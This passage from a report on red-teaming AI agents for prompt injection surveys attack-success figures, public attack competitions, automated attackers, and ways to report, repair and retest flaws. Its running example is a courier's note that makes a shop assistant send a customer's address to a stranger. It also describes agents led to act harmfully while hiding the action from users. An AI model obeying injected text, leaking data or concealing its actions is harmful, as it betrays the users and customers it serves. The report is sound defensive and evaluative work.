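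However, the researchers had turned off the Gemini defences that work outside the model, and the attack goals were all harmless. They also tried 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on. A version of their attacker that used GLM-5.3 succeeded in six within 25 attempts, and an older published attacker succeeded in two. The attacker, goals and budget had also changed, so the low figure doesn't show how much the defences helped. The researchers recommend using other layers of defence alongside model training.

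### Anthropic's tests and the system cards

Anthropic tests its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker tries and combines many techniques already known to work, so it is better suited to checking for known weaknesses than to finding new ones. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
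|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards made much more difference than the choice of model. However, these are percentages of attacks, not of environments.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give results for other settings. The next table shows only the Claude figures that were reported with a number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

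| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7 |
| | | 10 | 33.6 |
| | | 100 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0 |
| | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8 |
| | | 200 | 78.6 |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5 |
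| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0 |

In results from February 2026, Opus 4.6 withstood every attack when it wrote code but failed in most scenarios when it operated a graphical interface, so a single figure for a model is of little use. Anthropic reports that prompt injection was the area of agent safety in which Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved most over Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are independent and typical, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

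OpenAI reports robustness as the percentage of attacks that fail. Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection in October. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded hundreds of times as often as direct ones, though the two sets of attacks may have differed in difficulty.

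Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, so their results can be compared. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent can't be compared with GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 per cent or Gemini 4 Argon's 34 per cent, because the companies used different attackers, goals and scenarios, and Google's attackers had far more attempts.

Test results can range from nearly perfect to poor depending on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues note that replayed attacks from Gray Swan's public arena succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The swarm, which wrote new attacks for each scenario, succeeded in a third of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

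Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than the ones these Claude and GPT figures cover. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The older figures shouldn't be used to judge either release.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues that benchmarks whose attacks don't adapt give "a false sense of security". Competitors can study each failed attack and try a different one.

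The 2025 competition collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)* describes an attack by a medical assistant's own user, who persuades it over several messages to open and disclose another patient's records. This resembles the support assistant's flaw with order 1043.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next competition, which was held in late 2025 and concentrated on indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, so they had more information than most real attackers.

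In most scenarios, a successful attack had to cause the harmful action and keep it out of the agent's final message. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary to the user. A program checked whether the action had occurred, and a model judged whether the message concealed it.

Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low figure for Opus 4.5 can be misleading, because participants still found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

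Requiring the attack to be hidden also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those attacks passed the check on its message. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply harmful actions in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its official rate. The higher figures are more relevant to an owner who cares about every leaked address, hidden or not.

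Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that use graphical interfaces and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the success rate of attacks against it was weak and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance.

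Gray Swan has held several more rounds in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also describes a three-week bug bounty for indirect injection against agents in their production harnesses. The bounty should give better evidence about finished products than the 2025 round, in which each scenario began with a prepared conversation.

### Transfer between models and the US government's analysis

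After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5.

The researchers suggest that attacks that succeed against well-defended models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will usually beat weaker ones too. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on other models, which may have made attacks seem to transfer between models more often than they do.

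Some attacks worked almost unchanged across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A competition's results can therefore depend heavily on a few skilled people.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to design the analysis and receives data from the competition. The British AI Security Institute sponsored the competition and helped to design the scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once, but that some did much better than others, and that capability alone did not explain the differences. It concludes that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model, and that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do.

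Given the transfer results, an owner who wants to replace a resistant model with a cheaper one can test the cheaper one by replaying attacks that beat the resistant model, since many will probably work on both. Replaying attacks that beat a weak model against a strong one reveals much less.

CAISI's analysis isn't independent of the industry, because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper and their companies' models were among those tested. Gray Swan reduced one possible source of bias by hiding the models' names from participants.

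### Human and automated attackers

A fair comparison between people and agents requires the same targets and budget. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the late-2025 arena, and it found successful attacks in far more of them than the human competitors had. GPT-5.5, which wrote one attack without testing it, roughly matched the humans.

GPT-Red and the human competitors worked on the same scenarios, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red in one of its largest training runs, while the competitors had three weeks and a $40,000 prize fund. The result shows that a company with enough computing power can find attacks that a competition misses, but not that an agent finds more attacks per attempt or per dollar.

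The matched comparisons are between automated attackers. With the same number of calls to the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 on the arena scenarios. In another test, on different tasks, an attacker that revised its text after each reply did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

### PyRIT and what it can't observe

Most software owners can't train an attacker like GPT-Red, but many can use PyRIT, a free toolkit that Microsoft released in 2024. A tester supplies prompts and a target. PyRIT sends the prompts, scores the replies and stores everything in a database. If the target refuses, PyRIT can use another model to continue the conversation.

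The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software-security organisation, assessed how well PyRIT suits agents. The alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) finds it strong at automated conversations, scoring and record-keeping, and easy to run whenever developers change their software. But PyRIT doesn't track an agent's internal state or test how several agents work together, and it can't detect which tools an agent calls.

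The last gap matters most for model-to-tool vulnerabilities. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it will disable a firewall. PyRIT can score the sentence but can't detect whether the agent disabled anything. Missing harm that did occur is a worse error, and a scorer that looks for refusals would make it by passing the DTap agents that refused only after doing the harm.

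The evaluation overstates PyRIT's capabilities in places. It lists memory poisoning as supported, but its example only sends prompts that falsely claim the model was given permission earlier. The example writes nothing to a memory store, so the test would miss the stored attacks that *MemoryDojo* measured. The targets were also GPT-4 services, which were several generations old by 2026. The evaluation's percentages, such as 40 per cent support for testing whole systems, appear to be ratings of PyRIT's features, not measured detection rates.

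The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording the agent's real tool calls separately and comparing them with what the agent said. For the support assistant, a tester could use PyRIT to send the tickets and then search the test shop's mail log for the invented customer's street name.

### Results from weaker attackers

Many published experiments used attackers much weaker than the models available in December 2026. AgentFuzz and *ChainFuzzer* used GPT-4o to write their requests, and STAC used GPT-4.1 to plan its attacks. In VeriGrey's tests on AgentDojo, the target models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated the attack texts. Even ASPIRE, from October 2026, used Gemini 3.7 Flash as an attacker in its main results.

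In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were about equally good attackers, and Gemini 4 Argon was much better. It checked the other agents' best attacks more often and was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task. The researchers suggest that skill at prompt injection is correlated with skill at other kinds of hacking. Their evidence is limited because they compared only five attackers. GLM-5.3 scored far above Kimi K3 on a hacking benchmark but was no better at attacking Gemini 4 Argon.

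The flaws that older attackers found were real in the versions tested, but the failure of those attackers to break a product is now little evidence that it is safe. An owner who relies on a low attack success rate from 2025 should repeat the test with a current attacker. The old rates don't necessarily underestimate today's risk, because the target models have also improved.

A stronger attacker makes less difference where ordinary code, such as an ownership check, enforces the limit.

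## From a finding to a repair, and the safe conduct of tests

A confirmed attack helps a software owner only if a developer can repeat it and work out what to change. Suppose testers find that a courier's note on order 1042 can make the support assistant copy its reply to `[OUTSIDE MAILBOX]`. A developer told only of a "successful prompt injection" would have to search the whole program for the cause. A usable report has four parts.

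| Part | In this finding |
|---|---|
| Reproducible trace | Every message, tool call, argument and result, with the model version, the shop's starting state and the share of reruns in which the address leaked |
| Entry point | The courier's free-text field, which `query_orders` returns |
| Enabling condition | `send_reply` accepts any recipient the model supplies |
| Consequence | The mail log shows a customer's home address going to a stranger |

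The entry point can be hard to find when an agent has read dozens of documents. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes a tool that automates the search. In one AgentDojo test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool raised the share of malicious sources found from 25.5 to 83.4 per cent.

A scanner can also flag the right package for the wrong reason. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) therefore plants a flaw in an agent's skill, records the exact change, and counts a detection only if the scanner's finding matches that change. The paper's own scanner, running on Claude Sonnet 5, passed this stricter test in all 345 cases.

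### Where to repair the flaw

A developer could repair the courier's-note flaw in several places.

| Place | Repair | Guarantee | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | The code that sends mail rejects any address except the customer's registered one | No mail sent through that code reaches a stranger's mailbox, whichever tool requests it | Customers can't have a copy sent to anyone else |
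| Tool boundary: permissions | `send_reply` loses its recipient argument, and the harness fills in the customer's address | The model can't choose a recipient through this tool | The same, and staff need a separate tool for writing to couriers |
| Tool boundary: confirmation | An employee approves every message | No message leaves without a person's approval | Slower replies, and hurried reviewers make mistakes |
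| Data flow | One model reads the note but has no tools, and another chooses the tool calls without reading the note | The note can't directly choose a tool or a recipient | The assistant can't act on useful instructions in the note |
| Model | Training teaches the model to ignore such notes | None, although attacks succeed less often | The model may also ignore legitimate instructions |

A repair at the sink has to match the harm. A parameterised query, for example, wouldn't stop the reply from going to the stranger. Sink repairs can also be large. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repairs to MCP servers changed 204 lines of code on average, across three or four files. Four of the 41 repairs examined left the flaw exploitable.

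Progent checks each tool call against rules that limit which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of injection attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and a handwritten attack designed to get past it reached only 2.6 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the model was weak and the adapted attack used a single template. Such a system can also be relied on to block only what its rules forbid, and in Progent's automatic mode a model writes the rules.

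Confirmation protects the customer only if the reviewer can see the full message and its recipient. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor's dialog box hid part of what the user was approving.

The data-flow repair in the table follows Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, the model with tools handles untrusted text only as a variable whose contents it can't read. It could put a summary of the courier's note into a reply without reading the summary. The note could still make the summary false, but it couldn't add a recipient. The paper's own system is less strict and lets a model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, but lowers its privileges to those of the text's source.

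Strict separation can reduce task completion and increase token use. CaMeL, the fixed-program defence that completed no tasks on AgentDyn, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses a lighter check on where an action goes. Tools often return an email's sender or a payment's account in a dedicated field, while an attacker's text usually arrives in a free-text field such as a message body. If a recipient appears in a tool's results but not in the user's request, SPILLWAY normally requires that a read-only tool returned the recipient in a dedicated field and that the recipient doesn't also appear in free text. `[OUTSIDE MAILBOX]` fails this check regardless of how the courier's note is worded.

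The check also refuses some legitimate calls, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes when the user has asked for that. Fixed rules and a judge model can let some of these calls through. Lim and colleagues report that AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target in tests with three models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SPILLWAY also deletes suspicious text before the model reads it, and one of its deletion rules matches the markers around that attack. The check on recipients also can't stop harmful content from going to a permitted recipient.

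Training the model gives no guarantee, and even after PIPETTE's retraining, persistent attackers still succeeded on some tasks.

The best first repair for the courier's note is to remove the recipient argument. It's a small change, it works with any model, and few customers need a copy sent to someone else. Training can then reduce the remaining harm, such as a reply that repeats false information from the note.

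### Warnings in tool descriptions

An owner who can't change a tool's code can still change the text that describes it to the model. Shi and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a system called SpellSmith. They had first collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of the 53 vulnerabilities, 43 were taint-style, and attackers triggered 40 through tool calls. Yet only 7 per cent of the 1,856 tool descriptions they examined included any security guidance.

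SpellSmith uses a tool's name, description and argument format to estimate what damage the tool could do. It then adds a warning to the description that names the risky arguments and the kinds of request to refuse. The model also has to complete a step called reflection before each call, in which it reconsiders whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments are safe.

The test of the method on GPT-4o used 792 attack prompts based on the real vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

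| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 3.2 |
| With a general warning | 28.4 | 1.5 |
| With a warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| With SpellSmith's warning | 9.1 | 0.1 |

With both parts in place, an attack succeeded in only one of the 792 cases. But reflection alone stopped most attacks, and a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as SpellSmith's. The warnings may therefore work mainly by making the model more cautious. The tests included no harmless requests, so a model that refused every call would have had a perfect score. They also covered only one model, which was already old by 2026.

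Shi and colleagues present the warnings as an easier alternative to repairing code. They do take less work, but the flaw stays in the server, where another model or a direct request can still trigger it. A warning is most useful while the owner waits for the tool's author to repair the code.

### Turning attack traces into a runtime defence

In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (August 2026), Zhu and Yang use a red team's traces to block later attacks. Their attacker, TrajRed, gets credit for partial success. For each attacker goal, they list the tool calls that would achieve it. An attack that gets the agent through the first three of four calls scores 3/4, even if no harm occurs. They then train the attacker model on pairs of attempts at the same goal, so that it learns to favour the kind that got further.

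A defence called TrajGuard stores patterns from the most dangerous traces and supplies them to a separate model. That model scores the risk of the text a tool returns before the agent reads it, and of each proposed call before the harness runs it. A score of 0.75 or more ends the run.

The target agent ran on Qwen3-4B. The table compares TrajGuard with two simpler defences on AgentDojo, in per cent.

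| Defence | TrajRed attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9 | 42.8 |
| Injection detector | 6.4 | 27.8 |
| TrajGuard | 0.0 | 52.7 |

TrajGuard stopped every TrajRed attack with little loss of usefulness, but the study doesn't show that the stored traces were responsible, because Zhu and Yang didn't test the scoring model without them. A capable model that checks every tool result for hidden instructions might have blocked the same attacks without the traces.

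The 141 held-out tests were also fairly similar to the training runs. Each was a new pairing of a user task with an attacker goal, but nearly all the tasks and goals had probably appeared in other pairings during training, so TrajGuard may do worse against an unfamiliar goal. No attacker in the study adapted to TrajGuard, and its scoring model takes the attacker's text as input, so it could be vulnerable to injection too. The figures for harmless tasks are also uncertain, because the paper reports 54.0 per cent for the undefended Qwen3-4B agent in this comparison and 30.8 per cent in another, without explaining the difference.

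### Retesting a repair

A filter that deletes the words "please copy" would stop the courier's original note but not a reworded one. A tester who replayed only the original attack would wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) documents a similar mistake in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI could load and run a file of tools from the working folder without the operator's permission. Its developers added a permission setting, and in version 4.6.31 the original attack no longer worked. However, a second function that loaded tools for templates still ran the file. The remaining flaw received its own CVE identifier, and version 4.6.32 fixed it.

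Garware's harmless test file only left a marker to show that it had run. Each test also had a positive control, an authorised action that has to succeed. For PraisonAI, the control was loading the file with permission switched on. If the control fails, the test is inconclusive, because a program too broken to load anything would otherwise look repaired. If the control succeeds and the forbidden action fails, Garware records "no violation observed", which doesn't prove that the program is safe. PraisonAI was the only one of six hand-picked cases with a second path of this kind, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

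A version number can't replace a retest either. The CVE record for a flaw in CrewAI, another framework, listed no fixed version, and outside databases implied that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. But Garware found the flaw in the later release 1.11.0 and observed no violation in 1.11.1.

Retests of an agent also need many repetitions. For ordinary software, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes rebuilding the program, running the original attack ten times, and then running the project's regression tests and the developer's own test for the flaw. Ten runs may be too few for an agent. If an attack still works 10 per cent of the time, the tester needs 29 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

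A retest of the support assistant could have six steps:

1. Replay the original note repeatedly, each time from a clean state.
2. Give the forbidden call directly to `send_reply`, without the model.
3. Change the note's wording and its technique of persuasion.
4. Try to leak the address by other routes, such as a help page, an attachment or another tool that sends mail.
5. Check that ordinary customers still receive their replies.
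6. Let the attacker agents search again, with a description of the repair.

The second step is the quickest way to check a limit that ordinary code enforces, because the call should fail every time. The last step matters because replayed attacks, like those used to measure the 41-point fall from Mao and colleagues' patches, can't show how an attacker would respond to the repair. The owner should keep the successful tests and rerun them whenever the model, the harness or a tool changes.

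### Protecting the testers

Attacker agents read whatever their target returns, so a hostile target can try to manipulate them. Many also have access to a command line and passwords. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source tools that use agents to attack software and networks. With ten of them, someone who controlled the target could gain some form of access to the tester's machine. The researchers work for Cracken, which sells a tool of the same kind and so has a commercial interest in the result.

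They recommend designing these tools on the assumption that an attacker will take over the worker, the environment in which the agent runs commands. The orchestrator, which directs the agent and holds its passwords, should be separate. Their main design rules are:

- The worker runs in an isolated container with as few privileges as possible and shares no folders with the orchestrator.
- The worker holds no passwords or access keys.
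- Programs that need special privileges run in their own containers, and the agent can use them only through a few fixed options.
- All the worker's network traffic passes through an outside proxy, which enforces the agreed list of targets.
- Only the user can change that list.

These rules limit the damage if a target manipulates the agent. An attacker who controls the worker could still misuse it against permitted targets, and could leave false information in memory that later tests use. Pasquini and colleagues therefore advise sharing as little memory as possible between operations. But systems such as ASPIRE and PIMiner do better when they keep lessons from earlier runs. As a compromise, a person could review those lessons before the next test.

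Many tests of the support assistant don't need a powerful attacker. An agent can write courier's notes and read traces without a command line or internet access.

### Permission and side effects

Before testing starts, the owner and the testers should agree in writing on the targets, the permitted actions and who can stop the test. The shop's owner can authorise tests of the shop's assistant, but not of the courier's MCP server or the model company's systems. If the courier hasn't agreed, testers can replace its server with a stand-in that returns similar data, but they will miss any flaws in the real server. The attacker agent may not follow a prompt instruction to stay within the agreed targets, so the proxy has to enforce that limit.

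The safest target is a copy of the shop with invented customers, a mail server that records messages without delivering them, and a payment service that moves no money. Testers should cap the number of tool calls, the running time, the disk space and the model fees. A search for flaws like those AgentDoS found could fill a disk and shut down a live shop. After each run, testers need to restore the database, the files, the search index and the assistant's memory, because a note left over from one test could distort later ones.

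### Disclosure when several parties share the fault

Suppose an attack in the courier's note reaches the assistant through the courier's MCP server. The shop's developer can remove the recipient argument, the courier can restrict what people may write in the note, and the model company can train its model to resist similar text. Each party needs a different report. The developer needs the full trace and the condition that made the attack possible, the courier needs to know which field carried the attack, and the model company needs the prompt, the model version and the success rate over repeated runs.

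The developer's repair is the only one of the three that reliably stops the note from controlling the recipient, so the publication date should depend mainly on that repair. Waiting for the model company could delay publication indefinitely, because the company may never be able to remove the weakness completely. If the flaw is in the code of a public MCP server, every application that uses the server may be at risk, so the tool's author should instead hear first and the flaw should have a CVE identifier.

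Tool authors don't always act quickly. In Shi and colleagues' collection, maintainers gave 33 of the 53 vulnerabilities high priority and didn't respond to three. Repairs took 37 days on average, and the unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. While the shop waits for a repair, it can disconnect the tool or put its own check in front of it.

Traces can contain customers' details and passwords, so testers should remove these before sharing a report outside the organization. Developers repairing the flaw may need the exact attack text to reproduce it, but a public report can use placeholders to describe the attack path and the repair.
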